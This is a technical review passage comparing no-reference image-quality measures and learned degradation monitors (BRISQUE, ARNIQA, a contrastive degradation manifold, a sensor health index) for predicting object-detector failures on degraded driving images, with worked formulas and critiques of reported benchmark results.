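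The main argument for dropping human ratings is generalization. Zhang, Zhang and Bovik (2015), in *A Feature-Enriched Completely Blind Image Quality Evaluator*, point out that nobody can collect ratings for every distortion and combination of distortions, and that a model trained on ratings gives unpredictable scores for unfamiliar ones. They also criticize NIQE for describing the whole image with a single Gaussian, which loses local information. Their method, IL-NIQE, scores each patch separately and averages the scores. It also adds features for colour, gradients and texture at several scales.

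### Networks trained on ratings, text and distortions

Newer methods learn their features. *MANIQA* (2022) trains a network on human ratings. One branch predicts a quality score s for each small patch, and another predicts the patch's weight w. The image's score is the weighted average Σ w·s / Σ w, so a few important patches can count for more than a large, uniform background.

MANIQA ranked first in the no-reference track of a 2022 competition on images distorted by generative networks, which can add plausible but false detail. According to the MANIQA paper, some of these distortions don't annoy viewers, because some unreal textures are pleasing. Pleasing texture doesn't help a detector, though, and false detail could cause errors.

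CLIP-IQA uses CLIP, a network trained on images and their captions, which turns both pictures and text into vectors. If a is the similarity between an image and the text "Good photo", and b its similarity to "Bad photo", the quality score is

q = e^(100a) / (e^(100a) + e^(100b))

With a = 0.22 and b = 0.21, q is 0.73. Swapping the two values gives 0.27, so small differences in similarity change the score a lot. CLIP learned from captions, which mostly describe content, so its training did not require it to notice slight blur. QualiCLIP therefore trains CLIP further, without human ratings. It degrades clean photographs in increasing steps and adjusts the image network until each step makes the picture less similar to the "good" text and more similar to the "bad" one.

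*AgenticIQA* (2025) describes ARNIQA as a self-supervised model that learns a "distortion manifold", an arrangement of images by how they are distorted. During training, ARNIQA applies the same random chain of distortions to two different photographs and moves the vectors that represent them closer together, while moving the vectors of differently distorted images apart. A blurred street therefore ends up closer to an equally blurred forest than to a noisy street. A simple regression fitted to human ratings then converts an image's vector into a quality score.

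### The score and the embedding beneath it

ARNIQA computes an embedding vector, then uses regression to turn it into a score. A monitor based on the score can behave differently from one based on the embedding. Suppose the embedding has two numbers, one that rises with blur and one that rises with noise, and the regression subtracts both from 10. A blurred frame at (3, 0) and a noisy one at (0, 3) both score 7, although their embeddings differ. If a third number rises with a colour shift that viewers don't mind, the regression gives it a weight near zero, so even a strong shift barely changes the score.

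BRISQUE's 36 numbers can be used like an embedding. Mittal and colleagues trained a classifier on them to identify the type of distortion, and its median accuracy over the five types was 88.6%. It recognized white noise every time and blur 97% of the time, but it often confused JPEG2000 compression with transmission errors. The database's images with transmission errors had first been compressed with JPEG2000.

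A monitor can skip the regression and measure how far a frame's embedding lies from those of clean frames, for instance with a nearest-neighbour distance. This distance doesn't depend on human taste, but it still depends on which distortions the embedding learned to separate. Anyone testing "ARNIQA" as a monitor therefore has to state whether they use the regression score or the embedding distance. BRISQUE and NIQE rise as quality falls, so they already work as frame scores, while the scores of MANIQA and the CLIP methods need a minus sign.

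### Where appearance and usefulness part

NIQE can miss a smear that covers only a pedestrian. If it divides a 1280 × 720 frame into 96 × 96 pixel patches, each patch is about 1% of the frame but can hide a distant pedestrian. If a single feature averages 2.0 over clean patches, with a standard deviation of 0.2, and drops to 0.8 in smeared ones, a smear over the whole frame gives D = 6. A smear over one patch gives only 0.06, because the mean barely moves and the smeared patch also widens the frame's own Gaussian. Scoring patches separately and keeping the worst score would preserve the signal, but it would also flag harmless patches of blurred sky. MANIQA's weights could help if they favour the pedestrian's patch, but they reflect what influenced human ratings of the whole picture. *Spatially Localized Image Degradation Embeddings for Image Quality Assessment* (2026) applies the idea of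 local scoring to embeddings.

If a frame is dark but every car in it is visible, BRISQUE and NIQE may still rate it as nearly normal, because local normalization removes most of the darkness. For example, a pixel 20 grey levels above its surroundings, where σ is also 20, has Î = 20/21 = 0.95. If a short exposure cuts all brightness to 30%, the value only falls to 6/7 = 0.86. A nearly normal rating suits a monitor of detector failure but not a monitor of degradation. Real darkness also brings grain, which normalization amplifies on smooth surfaces such as asphalt, so the score of a night frame may depend more on noise than on darkness. A network trained on ratings of underexposed photographs can learn to penalize the darkness itself, even when all the objects are visible.

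The mildest image change tested in *Data Quality Matters* (Steinhauser, Reis and colleagues, 2025) was JPEG compression at quality 90, which reduced driving images to about a sixth of their original file size. Few viewers would see the difference, so a score that predicts their opinion should hardly change, but the detector's output still differed from its output on the originals. Across all the changes in the study, results varied most for small objects.

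**Fog and snow.** Normalization also hides the loss of contrast in fog. With the fog formula from the first section, a uniform transmission t multiplies both I − μ and σ by t, so

Î = t(I − μ) / (tσ + 1)

As long as tσ is well above 1, t nearly cancels out of the normalized value. In the densest *FogDrive* fog, a car at 25 metres keeps only 22% of its contrast, but a normalized value of 0.95 on that car falls only to 0.81. At 100 metres the value falls to 0.05, and the car is a smooth grey patch. A clean snowfield or an overcast sky is also smooth. In both cases BRISQUE mainly describes sensor noise, although the snowfield has lost no information. BRISQUE could therefore give a clean winter scene a high score and moderate fog a nearly normal one.

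Research on camera quality also reports the mismatch in these cases between human judgement and what a detector needs. *Evaluation of image quality metrics designed for DRI tasks with automotive cameras* (2023) notes that good image quality for computer vision still has no definition and that people detect contrast better than camera systems do. The definition may also have to vary with the detector. In *Image quality and object detection performance*, Bergstrom and Messinger (2024) measured how resolution, blur and noise affect both detectors trained only on high-quality images and detectors fine-tuned on poorer ones.

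### Predicting detector failures on road images

One remedy is to keep the methods of quality assessment but replace the human ratings with detector results. Venkataramanan, Facktor and colleagues did this in *Assessing the Impact of Image Quality on Object-Detection Algorithms*, using LIVE-RoadImpairs, a set of 789 road images taken from iPhone video. The images have real impairments, often several at once, including rain, snow, night, oncoming headlights, motion blur and a lens coated with a thin layer of plant oil to imitate fingerprints.

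They annotated 172 images for training and 50 for testing, ran the YOLOv3 detector on them, and gave each image an accuracy score:

S = Σ_i w_i · √(IoU_i · p_i)

For each real object i, p_i is the probability that YOLOv3 gives to the correct class, and w_i is the object's share of the total annotated area. S is the sum of w_i p_i over all real objects, and the failure rate is 1 − S. Weighting by area favours large objects. If a car covering 40,000 pixels scores 0.9 and YOLOv3 misses a pedestrian covering 2,000, S is still 0.86.

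The predictor filters the image at three scales and four orientations, because the early layers of detection networks contain similar filters. It summarizes the responses in each 50 × 50 patch with 60 numbers, then averages these numbers across patches, giving more weight to places where the training images often contained objects. Venkataramanan and colleagues give the example of a lens flare high in the sky, which can be the worst-looking part of an image without affecting detection of the car below it. Regression then maps the weighted average to S.

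| Condition | Measured accuracy | Predicted accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No visible impairment | 0.84 | 0.75 |
| Mild motion blur | 0.90 | 0.59 |
| Oily lens | 0.78 | 0.60 |
| Light snow | 0.71 | 0.58 |
| Strong motion blur | 0.67 | 0.52 |
| Light rain | 0.59 | 0.64 |
| Night | 0.45 | 0.44 |
| Out of focus | 0.39 | 0.43 |
| Heavy rain | 0.06 | 0.56 |

The measurements support distinguishing how an image looks from how useful it is. The oil was visible in the images but only slightly reduced YOLOv3's accuracy. Mildly blurred images scored higher than unimpaired ones, probably because their objects were easier to detect.

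The predictions are less convincing. YOLOv3 failed almost completely in heavy rain, yet the predicted accuracy was 0.56, close to the 0.59 for mild motion blur, the condition with the best results. A monitor with an alarm threshold of 0.5 would typically flag night scenes and let heavy rain pass. The heavy-rain figure rests on few images, since the annotated sets contain only 13. The mean error on single test images was 0.26 on a scale from 0 to 1, and 38% of predictions were within 0.2 of the true value. These figures are somewhat optimistic because Venkataramanan and colleagues tuned one setting of the regression on the test images.

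### Compression studies and the missing reference

*Correlating traditional image quality metrics and DNN-based object detection* is a case study comparing 17 quality measures with a detector's average precision on increasingly compressed driving data. Two measures that use the original image, IW-SSIM and DSS, had correlations above 0.9. BRISQUE, which doesn't use the original, exceeded 0.97 after it was retrained on compressed data.

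That result shows that retraining can adapt BRISQUE to a known kind of damage. It is weaker evidence that BRISQUE would work as a monitor, because compression was the only source of degradation. Stronger compression lowers both picture quality and average precision, so any score that follows the compression level will correlate with both. If the comparison uses averages over many frames, as average precision normally requires, the correlation would stay high even if the score could not separate a compressed frame from a clean frame of another scene.

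Steinhauser and colleagues compared 2,126 KITTI images with JPEG versions at five quality settings, the output of three versions of a neural compression method, and two simulated copies of the same drives. They computed mAP using the YOLO11m detector's output on the original images as the correct answer, so it measures consistency with that output, including its mistakes. LPIPS, which measures the difference between two images in the features of a neural network, correlated most strongly with mAP, at −0.74, with larger differences going with lower mAP. The correlation was 0.62 for SSIM and 0.58 for PSNR. For small objects, the LPIPS correlation weakened to −0.55.

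LPIPS cannot monitor a camera live because it needs a clean version of the same frame, and a camera in fog supplies only the foggy image. An earlier clear frame would not work because the vehicle has moved, so LPIPS would also measure the change of scene. LPIPS is useful offline, for example to choose a compression setting before recording test drives. Of the ten measures in the study, only entropy, the variety of brightness values, can in principle be computed from one image. Its correlation with mAP was the weakest of the ten, at −0.14.

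Beniwal, Mantini and Shah, in *Image Quality Assessment for Object Detection Performance in Surveillance Videos*, get around the missing reference by degrading the live frame further. They compress it with JPEG at quality 5 and compare the two versions in the first layer of Faster R-CNN:

quality = 1 − similarity(frame, compressed frame)

A sharp frame changes a lot because it loses a lot of detail, so it gets a high quality score, while a frame that has already lost its detail changes little.

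They tested the measure on 11 surveillance videos at several compression levels by discarding the lowest-quality frames and counting the missed objects in the rest. Discarding 20% of the frames removed about 35% of the misses, compared with the roughly 20% expected from random selection. The best existing no-reference measures, of noise and blur, removed about 28%, and PSNR, which compares each frame with the original, removed 21%. At the strongest compression level, the new measure removed 28%.

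The detector's own confidence worked better for false detections and badly placed boxes. This is consistent with uncertainty scores being weak at catching missed objects. Beniwal and colleagues also tried a weighted sum of quality and average confidence, which improved the placement of the remaining boxes but removed slightly fewer misses. Their quality measure may still mistake a clear view of a blank wall for a degraded image, because both change little under compression.

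## Monitors trained on artificial degradation

The human ratings and detector results used to train quality scores take work to collect. A newer family of monitors needs no ratings and no examples of a detector failing. Engineers degrade clean images with code that records what it did, then train a network to recognize the degradation, using those records as labels.

The record of how each image was degraded can supply several kinds of training label. *Image Quality Assessment using Contrastive Learning* (2021) treats every combination of distortion and strength as a class, so four distortions at five strengths, plus the undamaged image, would make 21 classes. Wischow and colleagues trained two networks to estimate physical quantities. One estimates how much contrast remains at eight levels of detail after blurring, and the other estimates the amount of noise, measured in grey levels. Of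 two camera monitors from 2026, the degradation manifold learns which images have gone through the same sequence of distortions, and the Global Sensor Health Index estimates the severity of twelve camera faults.

### Pairing different scenes with the same damage

Becker and colleagues, at the Fraunhofer IOSB research institute in Germany, attached a small extra network to a trained detector. It turns each frame into an embedding in three steps:

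1. Take the feature maps from six layers of YOLOv10-m, from the first layer to the end of the backbone. Early layers respond to fine-grained damage such as noise, while severe damage also changes the later ones.
2. Reduce each map to a short vector by attention pooling, a weighted average over positions in which the network learns the weights.
3. Join the six vectors, pass them through a small network and scale the result to length 1.

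Attention pooling addresses the weakness of plain averaging by giving each position a learned weight. In the earlier example, mud covered four of 400 positions and changed the average by 1%. If those four positions received a fifth of the total weight, the same mud would change the weighted average by 20%.

Training arranges the embeddings by damage instead of content. Each step begins with a random chain of distortions, a technique Agnolucci, Galteri and colleagues (2024) developed for quality assessment in *ARNIQA*. The distortions come from seven groups: blur, noise, compression, brightness, colour, spatial distortion, and sharpness or contrast. A chain contains at most one distortion from each group, in random order. Three of the seven groups can be picked and ordered in 210 ways, before counting the different distortions within each group.

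As in ARNIQA, the same chain damages two different photographs, and training moves their embeddings, called a positive pair, closer together and away from the other embeddings in the batch, the negatives. For an embedding a with partner p, the contrastive loss is

loss = −log [ exp(cos(a, p)/κ) / Σ_k exp(cos(a, k)/κ) ]

where cos is the cosine of the angle between two embeddings, k runs over the partner and all negatives, and κ is a constant called the temperature. Suppose κ is 0.5, the partner has a cosine of 0.8 and three negatives have 0.2. The fraction is 0.53 and the loss 0.64. If one negative rises to 0.8, the loss rises to 0.96. Negatives that resemble the anchor therefore contribute most to the loss.

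Becker and colleagues deliberately create such "hard negatives". They crop the centre of each damaged image to half its width and height, then enlarge the crop to the original size. Enlarging a 320 × 320 crop to 640 × 640 spreads each pixel over four, so the result shows much of the same scene with the same damage but at a lower resolution. To tell the two versions apart, the network has to detect a small additional loss of detail. Each batch contains six ordinary pairs and six cropped pairs, or 24 images, so each embedding has one partner and 22 negatives.

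The two images in a pair go through the same chain of degradations, but the strengths can differ. The loss may pull a lightly blurred street and a heavily blurred forest together, so the model learns the type of degradation more directly than its severity. Becker and colleagues stress that the embeddings cluster by type of degradation even though training used no degradation labels. However, the pairing supplies much of that information, because the training code pairs images that share a chain.

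### Distance from the average clean frame

The monitor's reference point is the prototype μ, an average of the embeddings of clean training images. Training computes it for the first time halfway through and then updates it gradually. The frame score is the cosine distance

S(x) = 1 − z · μ

where z is the frame's embedding and μ also has length 1. A frame whose embedding points 30 degrees away from the prototype scores 0.13, and one at 90 degrees scores 1. Like the density methods, the monitor can score a frame in which the detector finds nothing.

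Every training chain contains at least one distortion, so the contrastive loss compares distorted images with one another. The loss has no term that moves more severely distorted images farther from the prototype, which may explain why distance is an unreliable measure of severity. When Becker and colleagues averaged the distance over the COCO validation images at each severity level, the average rose at every step for 17 of 24 image-quality distortions, which resemble the training distortions, but for only 5 of the 19 corruptions in the robustness suite.

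For Gaussian noise, the distance tended to fall as severity increased, with a rank correlation of −0.90. Becker and colleagues partly blame uneven severity scales, but that explanation doesn't fit Gaussian noise, which grew steadily stronger by PSNR in their taxonomy paper. The monitor still separated noisy frames from clean ones almost perfectly at every level, so a high score can justify an alarm for noise without showing how strong the noise is.

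### What each component adds

Becker and colleagues removed components one at a time and also trained simpler alternatives. The table gives AUROC in percent on the mixture of corruptions.

| Variant | Severity 1 | Severity 3 | Severity 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full manifold | 88.64 | 89.75 | 97.14 |
| Plain averaging instead of attention pooling | 85.51 | 89.49 | 96.30 |
| Last backbone layer only | 81.87 | 87.56 | 92.75 |
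| No hard negatives | 86.00 | 87.58 | 91.54 |
| Clean-or-damaged classifier | 85.39 | 86.37 | 90.19 |
| Detector features without degradation training | 63.58 | 74.88 | 80.41 |

Using only the last layer lowers AUROC most at severity 1, by almost seven points. That fits the idea that a detector's later layers discard information about mild damage. Attention pooling adds three points at severity 1 but less than one at severity 5. Most of these corruptions cover the whole frame, so the test includes few cases where attention could help with local damage.

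Becker and colleagues designed hard negatives to make subtle differences easier to distinguish, yet these examples add 5.6 points at severity 5 and only 2.6 at severity 1.

The most informative comparison is with the classifier, which uses the same detector features and chains of damage but learns only to separate clean images from damaged ones. The full manifold beats it by seven points at severity 5. Without the extra cropped images used as hard negatives, the lead is 1.4 points at severity 5 and 0.6 at severity 1. Those images may therefore account for much of the advantage, and the contrastive arrangement for less. Training the classifier to tell the cropped images apart as well would test this. The paper gives one figure per variant, with no spread over repeated training runs, so gaps of about a point are hard to interpret.

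### Why the detector stays unchanged

Detector training, like classifier training, favors features that ignore image quality, while the contrastive loss favors features that respond to it. To measure this conflict, Becker and colleagues trained YOLOv10-m on a small version of COCO and compared accuracy on images of people. Training the backbone on the contrastive loss alone severely reduced detection accuracy. Training on a weighted sum of the detection and contrastive losses recovered much of the lost accuracy, but not all of it.

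In the main experiments, the monitor uses the detector's features without changing them, so detection accuracy stays the same. However, the monitor can use only the information about damage that happens to remain in those features after detector training. A new detector may need a newly trained monitor, but the detector itself needs no retraining.

Sharing the features keeps the added processing time low. The monitor adds 0.67 milliseconds per frame to the detector's network, raising its time from 4.87 to 5.54 milliseconds. With all processing included, the mean time per frame rises by 4.4%, from 14.82 to 15.47 milliseconds. By comparison, Hofstätter's 15 dropout passes cut a detector's speed to about a third.

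### Twelve simulated faults and one health index

The Global Sensor Health Index comes from a network that shares nothing with the detector. Aher built it on EfficientNet-B2, a compact image classifier, and trained it on KITTI street scenes with twelve types of simulated faults. For each type, it predicts the probability that the fault is present and its severity from 0 to 1. It also predicts an overall health value and a map of the damaged areas.

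The simulator sets a severity at random and applies either one fault or two that can plausibly occur together (never heavy rain with heavy snow, for example). It leaves some images clean. Fog and defocus depend on distance, so the simulator estimates the depth of each scene. It imitates dirt on the lens with soft, refracting blobs and adds glare around existing bright areas. Once trained, the monitor needs only the camera image as input.

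For faults that affect one area, the simulator records a map of the damage, and the network learns to reproduce it. The network's output predicts where the image is damaged, which differs from both epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty, although Aher calls it an uncertainty map. Averaging the map inside a detector's box and subtracting the result from 1 gives a reliability for that object. If the map predicted full damage in half of the box and none in the other half, the reliability would be 0.5. As with box uncertainties, an object the detector misses gets no reliability value.

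The health index combines the twelve severities s_i:

H = Π_i (1 − s_i)^(e_i)

The exponent e_i is a weight for the fault multiplied by a weight for its group. For a blocked lens it is 1.60 × 1.15 = 1.84. Health runs from 1 for a clean frame to 0, so 1 − H would serve as a frame score. Aher calls values of at least 0.9 healthy, values from 0.6 up to 0.9 degraded, and lower ones critical. A severity of 0.3 in a single fault gives:

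| Fault | Exponent | Health | Category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lens occlusion | 1.84 | 0.52 | critical |
| Glare | 1.65 | 0.56 | critical |
| Motion blur, defocus | 1.54 | 0.58 | critical |
| Fog, low light | 1.30 | 0.63 | degraded |
| Snow | 1.20 | 0.65 | degraded |
| Rain | 1.10 | 0.68 | degraded |
| Sensor noise | 1.05 | 0.69 | degraded |
| Exposure shift | 0.95 | 0.71 | degraded |
| Vignetting (dark corners) | 0.77 | 0.76 | degraded |
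| JPEG compression | 0.76 | 0.76 | degraded |

Aher multiplies the terms so that one severe fault can dominate the health score. A completely blocked lens gives a health of 0, regardless of the other severities. If the other eleven faults were absent, a weighted average that used the exponents as weights would still give 0.88. Multiplication also compounds moderate faults. Fog and compression at severity 0.3 are each "degraded" alone, but together they give a health of 0.48, which is "critical".

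Small errors add up in the same way. The twelve exponents sum to 15, so if the network predicts a severity of 0.01 for every fault on a clean frame, health is 0.99¹⁵ = 0.86, and the frame counts as degraded. The loss on the individual severities covers only faults that are present, so the loss on the combined health has to keep the estimates for absent faults close to zero. Aher does not report the false-alarm rate on clean frames, which would show how well this works.

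The whole network takes 2.27 milliseconds to process a 224 × 224 image on a fast graphics card. KITTI frames are about 1,242 pixels wide, and shrinking them to that size removes much of the fine grain, so detecting mild noise may require a larger input and more time.

### What the calibration error measures

Aher chose the exponents by judgement, giving the highest to faults that can quickly hide something important in one part of the picture. Training does not adjust them to fit a detector's results. In Aher's tests, the detector lost a fifth of its accuracy under compression, which has the lowest exponent, but never lost that much under glare, which has the second highest. The simulator also uses its own severity scales, so a severity of 0.3 for compression does not necessarily represent the same damage as 0.3 for occlusion. Choosing different JPEG settings would therefore change the health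 values as much as choosing a different exponent.

*HiRQA* (2025), a method for predicting image quality, instead rates a chain of distortions by the severity of the strongest one. Adding compression at 0.3 to fog at 0.3 would then leave the severity at 0.3. Measuring how detectors perform on images with combined faults could help decide between the two rules.

The main result for the index is a mean absolute error of 0.064 on simulated faults. The test calculates the correct health by applying the index's own formula to the simulator's severities, so the error measures how well the network reproduces that formula from an image. If Aher had set the exponent for occlusion to 0.5, the correct health for a blocked lens at severity 0.3 would be 0.84 instead of 0.52, and a retrained network might match the new values just as closely. The error therefore can't be used to judge which exponent better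 reflects the danger to a pedestrian.

Even as a measure of agreement, 0.064 is large compared with the healthy range, which is only 0.1 wide. Some errors are larger. For compression, the reported lead time implies that predicted health fell below 0.8 at a severity of 0.1 or lower, where the formula gives at least 0.92.

The error can still be used to compare network designs on the same task. It was 0.124 with ResNet-50 (an older, larger network), 0.081 with EfficientNet-B2 without the damage map, and 0.064 with EfficientNet-B2 and the map. Learning to locate the damage apparently helps the network estimate its severity.

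### Whether the monitor learns the simulator

The main objection to monitors trained on artificial degradation is that they may learn to recognize the simulator's output instead of real damage. Simulators can be very simple. *RGB cameras failures and their effects in autonomous driving applications* simulates dirt on the lens by overlaying frames with images from a set of 36 stock pictures. A monitor trained on those overlays could memorize all 36 and still fail to detect real mud.

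Researchers in other fields who train on artificial defects report the same problem. *Self-Tuning Self-Supervised Image Anomaly Detection* (2023) argues that such training works well if the artificial anomalies resemble the real ones. *nnOOD* (2022), a framework for locating anomalies in images, identifies overfitting to the artificial task as a primary challenge. Its designers stop training early and avoid choosing a model by its performance on artificial anomalies, because the model that performs best on them may have overfit to them.

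Wischow and colleagues found that a published noise estimator, trained on images with simple Gaussian noise, worked on that kind of noise but failed on real images and on noise from a physical model of a camera. They therefore retrained it on noise from the physical model.

Combinations of faults caused further errors. Wischow and colleagues' blur estimator, trained on blur alone, had an error of 0.6% on defocus 11 pixels wide. When they added sensor noise of 10 grey levels after the blur, the error rose to 60.4% because the noise filled in the missing fine detail. With photon noise of the same strength before the blur, the error was only 0.5%. A simulator therefore needs to combine faults realistically and apply them in a realistic order. To correct for noise, they blurred the noisy image by a known amount, estimated the total blur and subtracted the part they had added.

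The usual response to this problem is to apply distortions in random chains, which show the network many combinations and orders. *HiRQA* attributes the better generalization of models such as ARNIQA to this approach. *SHAMISA* (2026), another quality method, considers ARNIQA's set of distortions too limited and replaces fixed levels with continuous settings, varying one factor at a time within each group of training images. More variety makes memorizing harder, but it doesn't add kinds of damage that the simulator can't produce.

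Becker and colleagues also respond by using different code for training and testing, with training distortions from image-quality research and test corruptions from the robustness suite. This is a stronger test than Aher's controlled experiments, which use the same simulator for both. Becker's training and test sets still overlap, as both contain blur, noise and JPEG compression, and the manifold separates those from clean images almost perfectly. The monitor also scored 98.67% on fog at severity 1, although fog had no direct counterpart in the standard training, so it had learned more than the specific distortions it was trained on. It scored 82.90% on snow.

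A better simulator would not help much with detecting slightly darkened images, because a single image doesn't show how bright the scene should have been. A slightly darkened photograph looks like a clean one taken in weaker light. Although training included brightness changes, AUROC for darkened images stayed between 48% and 51% at the first four levels and jumped to 98% at the fifth.

Both groups also tested their monitors on real weather. In light snow, Becker and colleagues' monitor had an AUROC of 51.32%, about the same as guessing, when trained without weather effects. Adding artificial weather to the training raised it to 81.02%. Artificial snow evidently has something in common with real snow, but the improvement depends on the designers thinking to include it.

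Aher bases the simulated faults on physics and scene geometry, but accepts that no simulator reproduces a dirty windscreen, road spray, reflections and motion blur all at once. Aher expects unfamiliar mixtures to produce health values that are too low, which would cause false alarms rather than missed faults, but the controlled tests don't include such mixtures. The twelve faults also leave out dead pixels, wipers crossing the view, a misaligned lens and the slow ageing of a sensor.

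*Self-Tuning Self-Supervised Image Anomaly Detection* proposes tuning simulated anomalies using unlabelled images, some of which contain real anomalies. It reports better results than untuned methods on 41 detection tasks. A vehicle fleet could collect such images during ordinary driving, but faults such as a cracked lens might appear too rarely to influence the tuning.

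## The methods compared on the same corrupted images

Most of the studies so far tested only one family of monitor, and they used different images and measures, so their results don't show which family works best. Becker and colleagues tested all the families and their own degradation manifold on the same corrupted COCO photographs. The clean set was the 5,000 COCO validation images, and the degraded set was the round-robin mixture of 19 corruptions described earlier. With this many images, a monitor that scored images at random would get an AUROC within about one percentage point of 50%.

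The uncertainty scores came from nine variance networks, one for each combination of three detectors (Faster R-CNN, RetinaNet and DETR) and the three losses described earlier. Each network supplied five scores per frame, computed from its three most certain detections: confidence, class entropy and three measures of the predicted spread of the boxes. The normalizing flows modelled averaged features from a ResNet, and the five distance scores used features from YOLOv10-m. The quality methods ran as published, adjusted to COCO only by a reference point for the embeddings.

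The table shows the best variant of each family at severity 5, along with BRISQUE and the clean-or-damaged classifier. AUROC is in percent, and the last column gives the miss rate at a 5% false-alarm rate.

| Monitor | Degraded images in training | AUROC, severity 1 | AUROC, severity 5 | Missed, severity 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detector confidence (RetinaNet) | no | 52.91 | 77.65 | 53% |
| Flow on early features | no | 49.70 | 73.56 | 60% |
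| Activation histograms | no | 64.42 | 86.24 | 40% |
| ARNIQA embedding | yes | 73.60 | 85.74 | 37% |
| BRISQUE | yes | 74.69 | 82.51 | not reported |
| Clean-or-damaged classifier | yes | 85.39 | 90.19 | not reported |
| Degradation manifold | yes | 88.64 | 97.14 | 9% |

The methods differ most on mild damage. At severity 1, the best of the 45 uncertainty scores (class entropy from a DETR network) reached only 57.50%, and all the flows did no better than chance. With 5% false alarms, guessing would miss 95% of mildly corrupted frames, while the confidence score missed 90%, activation histograms 89%, the ARNIQA embedding 56% and the manifold 26%.

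Even with its 9% result at severity 5, the manifold would raise mostly false alarms on a vehicle that usually drives in good visibility. If 1% of frames had damage that severe, about 16% of the manifold's alarms would be correct, compared with 8.7% for the confidence score.

### Underplayed results

Becker and colleagues report BRISQUE only in the supplement, as a simple control. This 2012 method needs no detector and uses only 36 statistics per image, but it beat every uncertainty score and every flow at all five severities. It also beat every neural quality method except the ARNIQA embedding, which did better from severity 2 onward. Gram matrices and activation histograms did better than BRISQUE only from severity 4 onward.

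The choice of corruptions somewhat favored BRISQUE, because its training photographs contained noise, blur and JPEG compression, and ten of the 19 corruptions in the test are of those kinds. BRISQUE's results on fog and snow, where its local normalization should make it weaker, are not reported separately. Still, a more elaborate monitor should have to outperform it. The other two pixel-based controls did much worse, with brightness entropy reaching 60% at severity 5 and a combination of two frequency measures reaching 68%.

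The way a quality method scored a frame mattered as much as the choice of method. ARNIQA's quality score, which is fitted to human ratings, reached only 60% at severity 5, while the distance between an image's ARNIQA embedding and the average clean embedding reached 86%. MANIQA's score also did worse than its embedding distance (62% against 77%). QualiCLIP's score did better than its embedding distance (73% against 56%), perhaps because CLIP embeddings mostly represent what a picture shows.

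Becker and colleagues write that flows remain below 70% at severity 5, but two of the six flows in their table reach 73.56% and 73.45%. Both are still below the confidence score, so the ranking doesn't change.

The flow results also show a trace of the reversal that affects flows on pixels. At severity 3, the flow on early features caught 22% of corrupted frames at 5% false alarms, over four times as many as guessing would catch, but its AUROC was only 55%. Since the caught frames outscore nearly all clean frames, an AUROC this low means the other 78% outscore a clean frame only about 43% of the time. As a group, these missed frames therefore scored as slightly more typical than clean ones. This pattern would arise if noise raised the score and blur lowered it, but the paper doesn't report flow results for each type of corruption.

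A third discrepancy is that Becker and colleagues describe raw confidence as consistently the best signal from a detector, but for Faster R-CNN, class entropy beat confidence at severity 5 under all three training losses, by 2.7 to 4.4 points. For RetinaNet, class entropy stayed near 51% while confidence reached 75% to 78%. The best score therefore depends on the detector, and a score chosen for one model could lose most of its value on another.

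The determinant, which measures the overall spread predicted for a box, did worse than chance at detecting corrupted images with DETR trained on the energy score. Its AUROC was 46% at severity 1 and 31.5% at severity 5. As the damage grew, the predicted spread in position shrank for the most certain boxes. This would be expected if damage removes the difficult detections and leaves the easy ones, but it could also come from how this network extrapolates.

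### The manifold's blind spots

The manifold separated 13 of the 19 corruptions from clean images with an AUROC above 98% at every severity. The other six are below.

| Corruption | Severity 1 | Severity 3 | Severity 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 54.74 | 89.53 | 98.55 |
| Spatter | 54.95 | 86.97 | 99.92 |
| Saturation | 71.40 | 81.53 | 99.55 |
| Snow | 82.90 | 92.15 | 99.31 |
| Frost | 87.51 | 94.89 | 94.80 |
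| Elastic transform | 92.72 | 90.84 | 88.96 |

Mild brightness changes and mild spatter account for more than half of the manifold's total shortfall at severity 1. They also greatly raise the false-alarm rate needed to catch almost all degraded frames. Because they make up about 10.5% of the frames, a monitor that must catch 95% of all degraded frames has to catch at least half of the frames with these two corruptions. If it detects them at close to chance level, it must also flag nearly half of the clean frames.

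The measured figure is worse, with the manifold flagging 57% of clean frames to catch 95% of the frames at severity 1. The ARNIQA embedding flagged 52%, and manifolds built on three other detectors flagged 48% to 51%. At the same catch rate for severity 5, where the blind spots have mostly disappeared, the manifold flagged 9% of clean frames, while ARNIQA still flagged 50%. ARNIQA therefore seems to have blind spots that remain under stronger damage.

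Results on the milder distortions from image-quality research suggest that changes in tone are the common weakness. Besides the darkened images discussed earlier, brightened images were also hard to detect, with an AUROC near 50% up to level 3. Adding a constant to all pixel values gave an AUROC of only 65% at level 5, and a linear change of contrast gave 84% at level 4 but 57% at level 5. All three changes leave edges and texture largely intact. The drop in the contrast results may reflect the uneven severity levels that Becker and colleagues describe in their taxonomy paper.

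Several distortions at level 1 scored about 48%. If the degraded copies had carried extra JPEG artifacts, even imperceptible changes would have scored well above 50%, so at least in that set the manifold was not detecting the file format.

The results for individual corruptions don't fully match those for the mixture. If the 19 corruptions have equal shares, the AUROC for the mixture should be close to their average. The averages are 91.5% at severity 1, 96.4% at severity 3 and 98.8% at severity 5, but the reported values for the mixture are 88.6%, 89.8% and 97.1%. Random assignment of corruptions to images has too small an effect to explain a gap of almost seven points at severity 3, and rescaling the scores can't explain it either, because that would not change their order. Becker and colleagues give no explanation. The gap is twice the manifold's lead over the clean-or-damaged classifier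 at that severity, so small differences in the main comparison deserve little weight. The manifold's lead over detector uncertainty is far too large for this discrepancy to matter.

### How much comes from training on degradation

The comparison favours the manifold because its training included artificial degradation, including some of the kinds used in the test, while the detectors, flows and distance methods learned only from ordinary images.

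The controls from the previous section, which also use YOLOv10-m features, help separate the effect of the training data from that of the method. At severity 1, the manifold gains 25 points over features without degradation training, and the clean-or-damaged classifier gains 22. At severity 5, the gains are 17 and 10 points. Most of the manifold's advantage on mild damage therefore comes from training on damaged images. This comparison is approximate because the version without degradation training also averages its feature maps instead of using attention pooling.

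A second classifier learned to label images as clean or as one of five severity levels. It scored 84.87% at severity 1 and 89.49% at severity 5, slightly below the simpler classifier. Becker and colleagues had to train it on single distortions because a chain of several has no obvious severity level. Its training data was therefore less varied, so its lower scores don't show that severity labels are useless.

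Training on degraded images is not sufficient either. QualiCLIP was trained on increasingly degraded photographs, yet its score reached only 53% at severity 1 and its embedding did worse than chance. However, the best monitor trained only on ordinary images, nearest-neighbour distance, reached just 66% at the same severity. BRISQUE and the ARNIQA embedding scored eight or nine points higher than that, without training on COCO or access to the detector.

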